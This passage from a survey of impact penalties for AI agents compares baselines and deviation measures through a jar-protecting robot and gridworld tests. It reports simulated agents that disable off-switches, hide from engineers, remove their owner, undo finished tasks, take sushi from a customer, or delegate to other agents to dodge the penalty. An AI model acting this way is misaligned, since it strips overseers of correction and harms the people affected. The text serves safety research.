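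*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) continues this approach by subtracting a multiple of the harm rate at every step of a sequence of decisions. The method still needs a reference action, which the designer specifies or takes from an existing policy.

### Naming what is at risk

Each repair requires the designer to state in advance what is at risk and what makes it worth having. The fixed list names the jars, the payment assigns them a value, the minimum sets how many must stay, and counterfactual harm needs an outcome in which losing a jar counts as a loss. The vault remains possible when the designer leaves out part of why people want jars. Adding a term for use would rule it out, but only if somebody thought to add it beforehand.

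The same gap exists for everything else in the house. Suppose the robot needs soft material for the shelf and cuts up the owner's winter coats. Under all four repairs, this scores the same as using padding from a shop, because the coats are not on the list, earn no payment, and do not count towards the minimum or enter the outcome Y. The owner could add the coats, and then the curtains, but could never list everything. An impact penalty is meant to remove the need for a list by penalising the robot for changing the coats even if nobody listed them.

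## Choosing what to compare the world with

Armstrong and Levinstein build their impact penalty by subtracting a second term from the AI's score on its task:

U = u − μR

Here u is the score on the task, R measures how much the AI changes the world, and μ sets how heavily the change counts. Their R is not the risk measure R. It is high whenever the AI has a large effect, good or bad, and it can be zero while people are dying of something the AI did not cause. To keep the two apart, D stands for impact from here on and λ for its weight:

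U = u − λD

Armstrong and Levinstein want u to have a ceiling that the AI can get close to without much difficulty, and D to have no ceiling, so that the AI cannot make up for an enormous impact with an enormous gain in u. The jar robot's u is minus the number of breakages in the log, so it already has such a ceiling, at zero.

To calculate D, the AI needs a *baseline*, a state of the world to compare its effects with. Whether the penalty protects the jars depends largely on which baseline is chosen.

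### A world where the AI stayed off

Armstrong and Levinstein compare the actual world with one in which the AI was never switched on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine sending the switch-on signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then forecasts the future twice, once assuming the signal arrived and once assuming it didn't. Its impact counts as low if the forecasts are similar. They would also seal the AI in a box, so that people outside cannot see whether it is running and any visible effect must come from its decisions.

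The two worlds will always differ at the level of atoms. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe each world by its answers to a huge number of unrelated questions, an approach they call "twenty billion questions". Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds with the same answers count as the same. In one version, D is the largest difference between the two forecasts' probabilities for any full set of answers.

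Any drastic act should disturb many of these answers. A system that shut down the internet to stop spam would change share prices and electricity demand all over the world, so it would incur a penalty. Removing a large population to prevent accidents would disturb even more answers. The designer doesn't have to predict what the system might remove or how. Armstrong and Levinstein expect unintended high-impact plans to become harder to find fairly quickly as designers add questions, because a plan has to leave all the answers undisturbed.

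The questions do not need accurate definitions. "The closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange" can mean whatever signal comes down a certain wire, even if that signal is noise because the exchange does not exist. But designers have to leave out questions about anything too directly connected with the AI being on, such as its own electricity consumption.

Effects that the AI cannot predict don't count against it. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice narrowly wins. They don't want to call this a high impact, since any number of small things could have swung an election that close.

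Ten jars are a harder case than the internet, because crushing them would have no predictable effect on Io or Shanghai. A description coarse enough to leave out atoms may leave out jars as well. For a household robot, the questions would have to be about household details, such as the weight of the rubbish or how much light the shelf reflects. At the other extreme, Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and then set every variable to whatever value it liked. They hope the penalty would stop it before it got that far.

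### The shelf under three baselines

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split an impact penalty into a baseline and a *deviation measure*, the formula for how far the actual state is from the baseline. They compare three baselines:

- The *starting state* is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted.
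- The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action, with the results of its earlier actions left in place.

The inaction baseline is close to Armstrong and Levinstein's, but it assumes an idle robot rather than an absent one. The two can differ because an owner with no robot might have padded the shelf himself.

For the jars, let D be the gap between the expected number of intact jars in the house and the number expected in the baseline, ignoring all other questions. Suppose the robot acts once, at the start of the first year, and any padding stays in place. Each cell below gives the first-year penalty and then the second-year penalty, before multiplying by λ.

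| Baseline | Do nothing | Pad the shelf | Crush all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 2.0, then 3.6 | 0.5, then 1.0 | 10, then 10 |
| Inaction | 0, then 0 | 1.5, then 2.6 | 8.0, then 6.4 |
| Stepwise inaction | 0, then 0 | 1.5, then 0 | 8.0, then 0 |

In the first year, the penalty works as hoped. With all three baselines, it is much larger for crushing the jars than for padding, and it would also be much larger than for padding if the robot put the jars out with the rubbish.

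When a jar falls on its own, the penalty depends on the baseline. The starting state has ten intact jars, so under that baseline the robot is penalised for every breakage, including those it didn't cause. Under the other two baselines it isn't penalised, because the jar would have fallen anyway.

An agent penalised for changes it did not cause has a reason to prevent them, and doing so is called *interference*. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate it with a conveyor-belt restaurant, where a hungry customer waits at the end of the belt for a dish of sushi. An agent whose only task is to cross the room may take the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change from the starting state. Some of their simulated agents did this.

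*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) later made the idea exact. It sets the task reward to zero and tests whether the agent could still do better than by following the baseline policy, which is usually to do nothing. If it could, it has an incentive to interfere. The jar robot has this incentive when the baseline is the starting state, because the first-year penalty is 2.0 for doing nothing and 0.5 for padding the shelf. It would pad the shelf even if nobody had asked it to look after the jars.

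In this case the owner wants padding, because the robot's task is to stop a certain kind of change. A starting-state penalty that covered only the jars would work like the payment for surviving jars, with λ as the size of the payment. But a full penalty would cover the rest of the house too. The robot would have a reason to stop the owner from eating the bread or giving a jar to a friend. It could also lock the jars in the vault without being penalised under this D.

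The table compares averages, which hides the choice of how to account for luck. If the robot compares the actual number of jars with the average for the inaction baseline, then in a lucky year when nothing falls, it has ten jars against a baseline of eight. It could lower its penalty by breaking two. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a visitor who has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. They want the agent to let the visitor break the vase in those cases and to leave the vase intact in the other 90%. This requires comparing the agent's effects with what would have happened on that occasion, which they don't know how to do outside a simulation. Comparing forecasts made in advance, as Armstrong and Levinstein do, also avoids the problem, because a robot that plans to do nothing has the same forecast as its baseline, whatever happens later.

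### When protection is the impact

The inaction baseline has a particular weakness when the task is to reduce a risk, though it seems a natural choice for a robot that should leave the rest of the house alone. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. A single low-impact AI would not aim the laser that could deflect it, because saving the Earth would make an enormous difference.

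The jars have the same problem, and it gets worse over time. A jar left alone survives twenty years with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 0.012. On a padded shelf, the probability is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36.

| End of year | Intact jars in the baseline | Intact jars on a padded shelf | Penalty for padding | Penalty for crushing at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 8.1 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
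| 10 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 0.1 |

From the fifth year on, padding has the larger penalty. By the twentieth year the baseline contains almost no jars, so crushing every jar looks like a tiny change and saving three or four looks like a large one.

If the robot plans for twenty years and the penalty applies only at the end, no value of λ will make it prefer padding to crushing. Crushing has fewer logged breakages, 0 against about 6.4, and a lower penalty. Applying the penalty every year doesn't help, even though crushing has a high penalty in the early years, because the twenty yearly penalties add up to about 82 for padding and 40 for crushing. A high enough λ only makes the robot do nothing.

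The same problem is more serious when the thing at risk is a person. If a patient will die of cancer without treatment, a long-run comparison with inaction makes killing her today look like a small change and curing her look like a large one. The penalty for removing something at risk shrinks as that thing disappears from the baseline, which happens fastest where the danger is greatest.

One way Armstrong and Levinstein allow impact that people want is to compare only worlds in which the task succeeded. In their example, an AI gives stock-market advice, and its owners announce that the advice was good if their fortune grows tenfold. The penalty then compares a world with the AI and the announcement to a world with the announcement but no AI, where the owners got rich on a random tip. Since the owners get rich in both worlds, the AI isn't penalised for that, but it would still be penalised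 for taking over the stock exchange.

For the jars, the comparison would be with the lucky worlds in which all ten survived on the bare shelf. Armstrong and Levinstein want the chance of success without the AI not to be too small. If the jars break independently, the probability that all ten survive is about 0.11 over one year, which seems acceptable, but about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ over twenty years. The method can therefore be used to exempt a protector from the penalty when the danger is modest, but it works less well when the thing at risk would almost certainly be lost.

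Their solution to the asteroid problem uses two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice calculates one coordinate for the laser and Bob the other, and each considers only worlds in which the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses even if the coordinate is correct, so the impact penalty doesn't stop either AI from supplying it. Since both are actually running, the laser hits. The arrangement fails if the two can observe each other, as a pair of household robots would. A series of AIs could also have a large, unwanted impact together even if each had a small one. And a penalty tied to an agent's own actions may not constrain other systems that the agent creates.

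### Undoing a finished job

Suppose the owner stops using the breakage log and instead rewards the robot once, on the twentieth anniversary, for each jar still intact. The robot pads the shelf and can expect a reward for about 3.6 jars. The next morning, there are about 3.5 more intact jars than in the inaction baseline. Keeping them earns no further reward, and each one adds to the penalty for as long as it lasts, so the robot crushes them.

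This is *offsetting*, which means undoing the benefit of a completed task to return the world to the baseline. The new payment has corrected the fault in the log, so only the penalty now creates an incentive to destroy the jars.

Krakovna and colleagues give a shorter version in their 2018 paper. A vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so the agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Many of their simulated agents learned to do this. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of these experiments, attributes both interference and offsetting to the baseline but adds that the choice of deviation measure can reduce them. For example, a measure that counts only losses would let the robot pad the shelf without penalty. The penalty for crushing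 would still be only 0.1 by the twentieth year, because the shelf would be just as empty in the baseline.

People want some offsetting. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Vika (2020), the name under which Victoria Krakovna posts, considers an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shops. The agent should close the door behind it, even though this undoes its own action. Opening the door is only a means to the shopping, whereas keeping the vase intact is the reason for taking it off the belt. A baseline contains no information about which effects are the purpose of the task.

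The delay before offsetting also matters. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) suggests that short-term offsetting may often be harmless, but that reversing an old change could do severe harm because people may have made decisions that depend on it. For example, the owner may have promised the jars to a museum by the twentieth anniversary.

Vika's remedy is to keep the inaction baseline and reward the agent in every state where the task remains done. The owner would reward the robot every year for each intact jar, and the robot would keep the jars as long as the reward exceeded the penalty. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise three objections. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore the side effects of the states it is rewarded for. Second, an agent that keeps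 receiving rewards after it has finished has a reason to resist being switched off. Third, many tasks have no distinct state in which they are complete. This last objection applies to most efforts to reduce a risk, because a jar that is intact now could still break later.

When the reward cannot take this form, Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a reward. After the anniversary bonus, the baseline would then contain the surviving jars. The suggestion assumes rewards are rare. If the robot earned one every year, the baseline would restart every year, making the method close to the stepwise version.

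### Doing nothing from this moment

The stepwise inaction baseline removes the incentive to offset. The robot is penalised once for padding the shelf, at the time it does so. After that, the baseline includes the padded shelf and the jars on it. If the robot crushed the remaining jars in year twenty, it would be penalised for the 3.4 jars that would otherwise be expected to last another year. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still prefers this baseline, because it doesn't penalise the agent repeatedly for a single action, or at all for not acting.

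The stepwise inaction baseline compares the result of each action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step. In its simplest form, it misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact a moment later, so the agent is not penalised for breaking it. By the time the vase hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing since letting go, so there is still no penalty. Designers therefore add *inaction rollouts*, which simulate what would follow if the agent did nothing more. They run one simulation from the state after the action and another from the baseline state, then compare the two.

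For a protector, rollouts bring back the earlier difficulty. If the robot looks one year ahead when it chooses, the expected penalty is 1.5 for padding and 8.0 for crushing. If it looks twenty years ahead and compares only the final states, the expected penalty is 3.5 for padding and 0.1 for crushing. A shorter look-ahead reduces the penalty on lasting protection but leaves out slow damage. The stepwise baseline protects the jars once the padding is in place, but it doesn't determine whether the robot will choose padding.

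Rollouts also fail to deal with harm the agent has already set in motion. In a version of the door example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, wind will knock over a vase if the door is left open. The agent is penalised for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the baseline of doing nothing includes a broken vase, so the agent has no incentive to prevent it.

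Vika describes a more dangerous case, in which a car has to accelerate to reach its destination. Once it is moving, doing nothing will take it through a red light and into a pedestrian. The agent was already penalised for that outcome when it accelerated, and it may be penalised again if it brakes. For this reason the 2020 paper recommends going back to the inaction baseline, although the 2018 paper had favoured the stepwise one.

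On a winding road, a car whose driver does nothing will crash at the next bend. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that if an agent's actions are compared with doing nothing from that moment on, it will not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would spill in the crash anyway. They suggest "following the road" as a better default than inaction, but find it hard to define such defaults without reference to a particular task. Comparing with a world where the agent never acted at all does not always solve the problem. Lindner and colleagues note that if the agent takes over from a human driver at speed, this baseline also contains a crash.

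### Default or safe?

These cases lead to a disagreement about what a baseline is for. The 2020 paper treats it as a description of what happens by default, which may be terrible. It is meant to filter out events that the agent did not cause, so that the agent has no reason to interfere with them. In the comments on Vika's post, one reader asks whether the baseline should include a judgement of whether the default is good or bad. Vika replies that impact measures don't include such judgements, and that specifying what *should* happen usually requires human input specific to the environment.

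Lindner and colleagues want the baseline to represent a safe policy, one in which the system does not harm its environment or itself. Standing still may be such a policy for a cleaning robot. For continuous control tasks such as driving, they suggest that experts might design a safe policy by hand, though this takes time and isn't always possible. They consider the general problem unsolved.

A designer cannot call a policy safe without deciding what counts as harm, so on this view the baseline contains a value judgement. Lindner and colleagues make this argument most directly about the deviation measure. In their example, an AI runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases, compared with an idle plant. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Changing λ, the weight of the penalty, does not correct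 this, because the measure treats all waste alike.

The default view also reflects value judgments, at least when the task is protection. A filter that excludes every event the agent did not cause also excludes the harm the agent is meant to prevent. Choosing inaction as the baseline means accepting a house in which the jars break and penalising the robot for any improvement.

The owner could choose a padded shelf as the baseline instead. By the twentieth year, padding would carry no penalty, doing nothing would carry a penalty of 3.5 and crushing would carry one of 3.6. Nobody would have to list the coats either. In the baseline house, the padding comes from a shop and the coats hang undamaged in the wardrobe, so cutting them up would count as a change. But the owner has to know in advance that padding is the right way to protect jars. If the robot found a better way, such as bolting the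 shelf to the wall, it would be penalised for the extra jars it saved.

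## Measuring how much has changed

A baseline gives the robot a second world to compare with its own, but the robot also needs a deviation measure to turn that comparison into a number. One such measure is the difference in the number of intact jars. This protects only jars, whereas an impact penalty is supposed to protect the coats too, without anyone having to list them.

The physical size of a change is a poor measure of its importance. Naiff and Goel repeat an argument by Stuart Armstrong about an AI whose actions have very slightly unbalanced the Earth, which shifts the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Killing every human would move far less matter than that, so it would barely increase a penalty based on the amount of matter moved.

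Since 2018, several researchers have measured change by comparing what the agent could still bring about from the actual state with what it could bring about from the baseline. Under this measure, breaking a vase counts as a change because the agent can no longer bring about any future that contains the vase.

### Getting back to the baseline

The simplest of these measures depends on how hard it would be to return to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

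reach(x; y) = the highest possible value of E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and the agent follows whichever policy makes the result highest. With γ at 0.99, a state five steps away has a reachability of about 0.95. A state the agent can never get to has a reachability of 0. If γ is 1, distance no longer matters, and reachability is the highest probability of ever arriving.

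The *unreachability* measure is then

D(s; b) = 1 − reach(s; b),

where s is the actual state and b the baseline.

We can apply this to the jars, leaving out the shaky shelf for now so that a jar disappears only if the robot crushes it. The state of the house is the number of jars left, from 0 to 10, so there are eleven states. The robot can lower this number but not raise it. The baseline is 10, and γ is 1.

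If the robot crushes one jar, it can never get back to ten, so D is 1. D is also 1 if it crushes all ten. Once one jar is gone, through an accident or because the task required it, the robot has already incurred the full penalty and the penalty gives it no reason to spare the rest. Krakovna and colleagues make the same point about an agent that has to break eggs for an omelette. Its penalty would be no larger for setting the kitchen on fire than for breaking an egg.

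The stepwise inaction baseline helps a little, because it drops to nine jars after the first is crushed, and crushing the next jar then adds another penalty of 1. A robot would get a total penalty of 10 for crushing the jars one at a time, but only 1 for sending all ten to the crusher in a single action, so it would have a reason to do all the damage at once.

### Counting the states that are lost

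*Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, depends on every state the agent could have reached, not just the baseline:

D(s; b) = the average, over all states x, of max(0, reach(b; x) − reach(s; x)).

For each state, the formula counts any loss in reachability compared with the baseline and ignores any gain. With ten jars, the robot can reach all eleven states. With nine, it can reach ten of them, so the penalty for crushing one jar is 1/11, or about 0.09. With none, it can reach only the empty shelf, and the penalty is 10/11, or about 0.91. Each jar the robot crushes adds 1/11 to the penalty, so it always has an incentive not to crush the next one.

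In this small world, relative reachability is the shortfall in jars divided by eleven, so the earlier results for a measure that counts only losses also apply to the shaky shelf. Padding incurs no penalty, and with the inaction baseline the penalty for crushing everything falls from 8/11 at one year to about 0.01 at twenty.

Relative reachability also detects when one loss replaces another. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a world with two vases and four possible states. Suppose the first vase is broken in the actual state and the second is broken in the baseline. The agent can reach two states in either case, so a penalty on lost empowerment (the agent's overall control over the future) could be zero. Relative reachability gives a penalty of 1/4, because the agent can no longer reach the state in which only the first vase survives.

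In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues arrived at nearly the same measure from a different starting point. They reasoned that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. Their *future-tasks* method therefore gives the agent an extra reward for remaining able to complete a task it hasn't yet received. Each possible task is to reach a particular state, and all are equally likely. For the jars, there would be eleven tasks, one for each number of jars from zero to ten. After crushing all ten, the robot could complete only the task of having none, so it would lose 10/11 of the extra reward.

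The basic version multiplies a weight by the average of E[γᴺ] over the tasks, where N is the number of steps to the goal. It has no baseline, so the agent gains by keeping every future task achievable. Krakovna and colleagues analyse a world with two states, in which the first turns into the second by default and cannot return. If the first state is an intact jar, the second is a broken one and γ is 0.99, the agent will save the jar unless a future task is at least 100 times as likely to call for a broken jar as for an intact one. This helps the jar's owner, but the same incentive can lead the agent to keep sushi from the hungry customer at the belt.

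To stop such interference, they add an imaginary second agent that starts from the baseline state. Both agents head for the goal, and the real one earns its reward only when both have arrived:

reward for a task = E[γ^max(N, N′)],

where N′ is the second agent's number of steps. A future that the baseline already rules out earns nothing, so the agent has no reason to save it. In a deterministic world, where each action has only one possible result, Krakovna and colleagues show that this reward produces the same incentives as relative reachability. Their proof that it prevents interference also covers only the deterministic case.

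### Goals instead of states

Reachability treats all states alike, and computing it for every pair of them soon becomes impossible. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose *attainable utility preservation*, which uses a limited set of auxiliary goals. Each goal is a reward function, and the agent learns its Q-values, which estimate how well it could pursue that goal if it tried. The penalty for an action a in state s is

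D = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where the sums run over the auxiliary goals and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent never has to pursue any of these goals. The numerator adds up how much the action changes its ability to do so, and the denominator puts the result on a scale that does not depend on the size of the rewards.

Turner and colleagues argue that an action that interferes with many goals probably interferes with the right one too, even if the right one is not in the set. For example, spilling paint in a factory interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor, including goals nobody thought of.

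The measure also covers one kind of removal described earlier, in which a robot switches itself off to stop its score from falling. A robot that is off can't pursue any goal, so all its auxiliary Q-values drop to zero and D is exactly 1.

For the jars, suppose an auxiliary goal assigns each of the eleven states a random number between 0 and 1, and the robot's ability to pursue it is the highest number among the states it can still reach. This leaves out travel time and the scaling. The highest of k such numbers averages k/(k + 1), so the average is 11/12 with ten jars intact, 10/11 with nine, and 1/2 with none. The expected penalty is therefore about 0.008 for crushing one jar and 0.42 for crushing all ten. The difference is large because the one state lost by crushing a single jar is rarely the state with the highest number, while the ten states lost by crushing every jar usually include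 it.

Relative reachability and attainable utility look quite different, but both are cases of one formula. Krakovna and colleagues introduced it under the name *value difference* in a 2019 revision of their paper on relative reachability, and Naiff and Goel restate it in their review:

D(s; b) = Σ wₓ f(Vₓ(b) − Vₓ(s)).

Here x ranges over sources of value, Vₓ is how well the agent could do according to source x, wₓ is a weight, and f determines how differences count. Relative reachability uses one source for each state. Vₓ is the reachability of that state, each weight is one divided by the number of states, and f keeps losses and sets gains to zero. For attainable utility, the sources are the auxiliary goals, the weights scale the penalty, and f takes the absolute value, so gains and losses both count.

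These choices are separate in the formula, so a designer can combine relative reachability with absolute values, or attainable utility with losses only. Experimenters have tried both combinations.

### Replacement jars

All the figures so far assume that a lost jar stays lost. Suppose instead that the robot can buy replacements, and the state still records only the number of jars. The robot can then get from any number to any other, so with γ at 1, unreachability and relative reachability are both zero in every state. Neither measure would penalise the robot for crushing ten heirloom jars and replacing them with supermarket ones. It wouldn't have to buy the replacements, because being able to buy them is enough to avoid the penalty.

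Discounting restores a small penalty for the empty shelf. If γ is 0.99 and the robot can crush or buy one jar per step, the relative reachability penalty is about 0.026 with no jars left, compared with 0.91 if the robot cannot replace them. The penalty returns to zero once ten new jars are in place, because the state description records only the number of jars. Similarly, if a town were described only by its population, replacing everyone in it would carry no lasting penalty.

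A designer can close this gap by naming each jar, which gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, states, one for every possible set of surviving jars. But half of those states contain jar A and become unreachable once it is crushed, so crushing A alone gives a relative reachability penalty of 0.5. Crushing a second jar adds 0.25, a third adds 0.125, and each further jar adds half as much as the one before. Once a robot has crushed five jars, crushing the other five adds only about 0.03 in total.

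| Jars left | Unreachability | Relative reachability, jars counted | Relative reachability, jars named | Attainable utility, random goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.999 | 0.42 |

The table assumes that nothing can replace a lost jar. Naming the jars doesn't make any of them more valuable, yet it multiplies the penalty for losing the first one by 5.5. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback, because people often care about some states much more than others. With suitable weights, the penalty for losing the tenth jar could be as large as for the first, but the formula would then depend again on somebody's judgement of what jars are worth.

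In large worlds, the agent may never be able to restore a state exactly but can get close. One version of reachability allows for this by scoring a state as e^(−δ), where δ is the distance between that state and the closest one the agent can reach. Unreachability is 1 minus this score. If the designer sets the distance between ten heirlooms and ten supermarket jars at 0.1, replacing the heirlooms with the jars gives an unreachability of about 0.1. How well the penalty protects the heirlooms therefore depends on the distance the designer chose.

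### Goals that have nothing to do with jars

Attainable utility can also miss changes, depending on the choice of auxiliary goals. Suppose a designer draws 30 goals at random from a long list of household tasks, and only one task in a thousand involves jars. There is a 97% chance that none of the 30 goals involves jars. In that case, crushing the jars would add nothing to the penalty, because the robot can do tasks such as laundry equally well without them. Even if exactly one of the 30 goals needs jars and its value falls from 1 to 0, the average change is only about 0.03.

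Goals that assign a random number to every state of the whole house do involve jars, but they can fail in another way. Suppose the robot can arrange the rest of the house in 1,000 ways, whatever happens to the jars. It can then reach 11,000 states with ten jars and 1,000 with none. The highest of 1,000 random numbers is already very close to 1, so some arrangement without jars will suit a random goal about as well as any arrangement with them would have. By the same calculation as before, the expected penalty for crushing all ten jars falls from 0.42 to about 0.0009. Relative reachability stays at 0.91 because the robot still loses ten elevenths of the states.

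Turner and colleagues expect that an agent in a more realistic setting would do better with a few goals somewhat relevant to its work. They imagine training it to handle vases, then to clean, then to use the factory's equipment, and keeping the Q-values from each stage. A jar robot could begin by learning to handle jars. That would work, and it requires much less than listing everything the robot must not do, but a designer would still have to think of including jars in the training.

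### Losses, gains and the people in the way

Turner and colleagues count gains in an agent's ability to pursue goals as well as losses, even though gains might seem harmless. They do this because a measure that counts only losses would not penalise an agent for hiding from engineers who want to correct it. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, hiding leaves the agent more able to pursue every goal than it would be if it were off, so the measure would find no loss to penalise.

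The same reasoning applies to removing people, who take up space, use resources and hold the off-switch. Suppose a robot has ten auxiliary goals. Getting rid of its owner raises its ability to achieve nine of them from 0.4 to 0.6, because nobody interrupts it, and lowers its ability to achieve the tenth from 0.5 to 0, because that goal needs the owner. If only losses count, the average penalty is 0.05. If gains count too, it is 0.23. If the designer added up the changes with their signs, the gains would outweigh the loss, and the penalty would reward the robot for removing its owner.

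Relative reachability does better here than a losses-only version of attainable utility, provided its states record whether the owner is alive. If he dies, every state in which he is alive becomes unreachable, so the loss is large no matter how much the robot gains elsewhere.

However, counting gains can also penalise useful actions. Padding the shelf creates a gain because it makes it possible to have more jars next year than the inaction baseline allows. Losses-only relative reachability gives this no penalty, while the absolute version gives it a penalty of 1.5/11, or about 0.14. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising differences can hinder desirable changes more than penalising losses does. A protector's job is to make desirable changes, so this problem affects it more than most agents.

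Even the absolute version has a weakness with delayed effects, because a Q-value is calculated as if the agent will act as well as possible from the next step on. Suppose an agent has two steps left in which to disable its off-switch, and its one auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step it stays on. With γ at 0.996, disabling the switch now has a Q-value of 250, and waiting one step before disabling it has a Q-value of 249. The penalty for disabling it now is therefore only 1 before scaling, although the action prevents the agent from being shut off permanently. Turner and colleagues fix this with inaction rollouts. The simulation in which the agent leaves the switch alone then ends in shutdown, so the gap between the two simulations is far larger.

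Naiff and Goel point to a more general limit, which is that these measures are *indexical*, meaning that they compare what the agent itself can do rather than what the world is like. An agent penalised for gaining abilities could build a second agent with those abilities and give up control of it, or persuade a person to act on its behalf. They conclude that such arrangements can get round a penalty on gains but not directly round a penalty on losses. However, an agent that has gained power in this way has a great many actions open to it, and may be able to change the world drastically while keeping all its own options. Armstrong and Levinstein's twenty billion questions avoid this particular problem because the answers describe the world, whoever changed it.

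### Tests in small worlds

Researchers have tested these measures mainly in *gridworlds*, simulated rooms made of a few dozen squares. Krakovna and colleagues ran the widest comparison for the 2019 revision of their paper. They combined all three baselines with unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility, both with and without discounting, and counted either losses only or absolute differences. They left out attainable utility without discounting because it did not converge. They trained each agent by trial and error over 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 runs.

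Three of the rooms test for different faults. The sushi belt described earlier tests for interference, and the belt with the vase tests for offsetting. In the box room, a box blocks the path. The quick route pushes the box permanently into a corner, and a slightly longer route pushes it to where the agent can still move it. A score hidden from the agent is 1 for the desired behaviour and 0 for the undesired one.

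| Room | No penalty | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | Relative reachability and attainable utility score 0; unreachability does not interfere | All near 1 | All near 1 |
| Vase | 0.98 | All do well | Most versions put the vase back | All do well |
| Box | 0 | Unreachability scores 0; the other two near 1 | Same | Same |

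In the box room, both routes are irreversible because the agent ends up on the far side of the box. Unreachability is therefore at its maximum either way, so the agent takes the quick route, just as a jar robot that has lost one jar has no reason to spare the others. Unreachability passes the sushi test only because the agent can't get back to its starting state whatever it does, so saving the sushi would not lower its penalty.

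In the vase room, whether the agent offsets depends on the measure as well as the baseline. Without discounting, a losses-only measure gives no penalty for taking the vase off the belt, because the agent can always put it back. The agent then has nothing to offset, so it leaves the vase off the belt. Every version that counts absolute differences led to offsetting under the inaction baseline.

An agent with no penalty already does well in the sushi and vase rooms, so those rooms can only show harm that a penalty causes. The box room is the only one of the three that tests whether a penalty prevents damage. Krakovna and colleagues also tried eight penalty weights for each combination and kept the one with the best hidden score, which a designer outside the laboratory could not do. The successes therefore show only that a suitable weight exists. The failures are stronger evidence because none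 of the eight weights prevented them.

In a fourth room, the agent could disable an off-switch. With the inaction baseline, it did so under the losses-only versions of relative reachability and attainable utility but not under the absolute versions, as expected from Turner and colleagues' argument.

Turner and colleagues ran five tests of their own in 2019. For each trial, they drew 30 auxiliary goals at random, each assigning a number between 0 and 1 to every state. The agent learned the Q-values for these goals over 6,000 episodes, and the main version then used those values to plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the room.

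| Side effect to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability (inaction baseline) | Attainable utility, losses only | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person, who then disappears | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling the off-switch | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Rescuing a vase and putting it back | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
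| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The last two columns use the stepwise baseline. Relative reachability fails the vase test because it uses the inaction baseline. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five tests with the stepwise baseline and absolute differences. A simpler learning agent that does not plan ahead failed the off-switch test because of the one-step comparison described above.

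In Turner and colleagues' experiments with the crate, five random goals were enough. They take this as evidence that goals are correlated, so protecting a few protects many others. It is some evidence, but the rooms are so small that a crate stuck in a corner removes a large share of all possible states, much as crushing ten jars does when the house has only eleven. The calculation with 11,000 states suggests that purely random goals would protect much less in a large world.

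In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-tasks method on the sushi and box rooms, a room with a vase on the shortest path, and two puzzles in which boxes stand between the agent and some coins. The figures below are the average number of bad acts per episode.

| Extra reward | Interference with sushi | Vase | Box | Two-box puzzle | Three-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
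| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline, approximated | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory on the three-box puzzle. The last row uses a small neural network to estimate how quickly the agent could reach each goal. This version prevents about two thirds of the damage in the largest puzzle, whereas the exact method prevented all of it in the puzzles it could run on.

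### SafeLife

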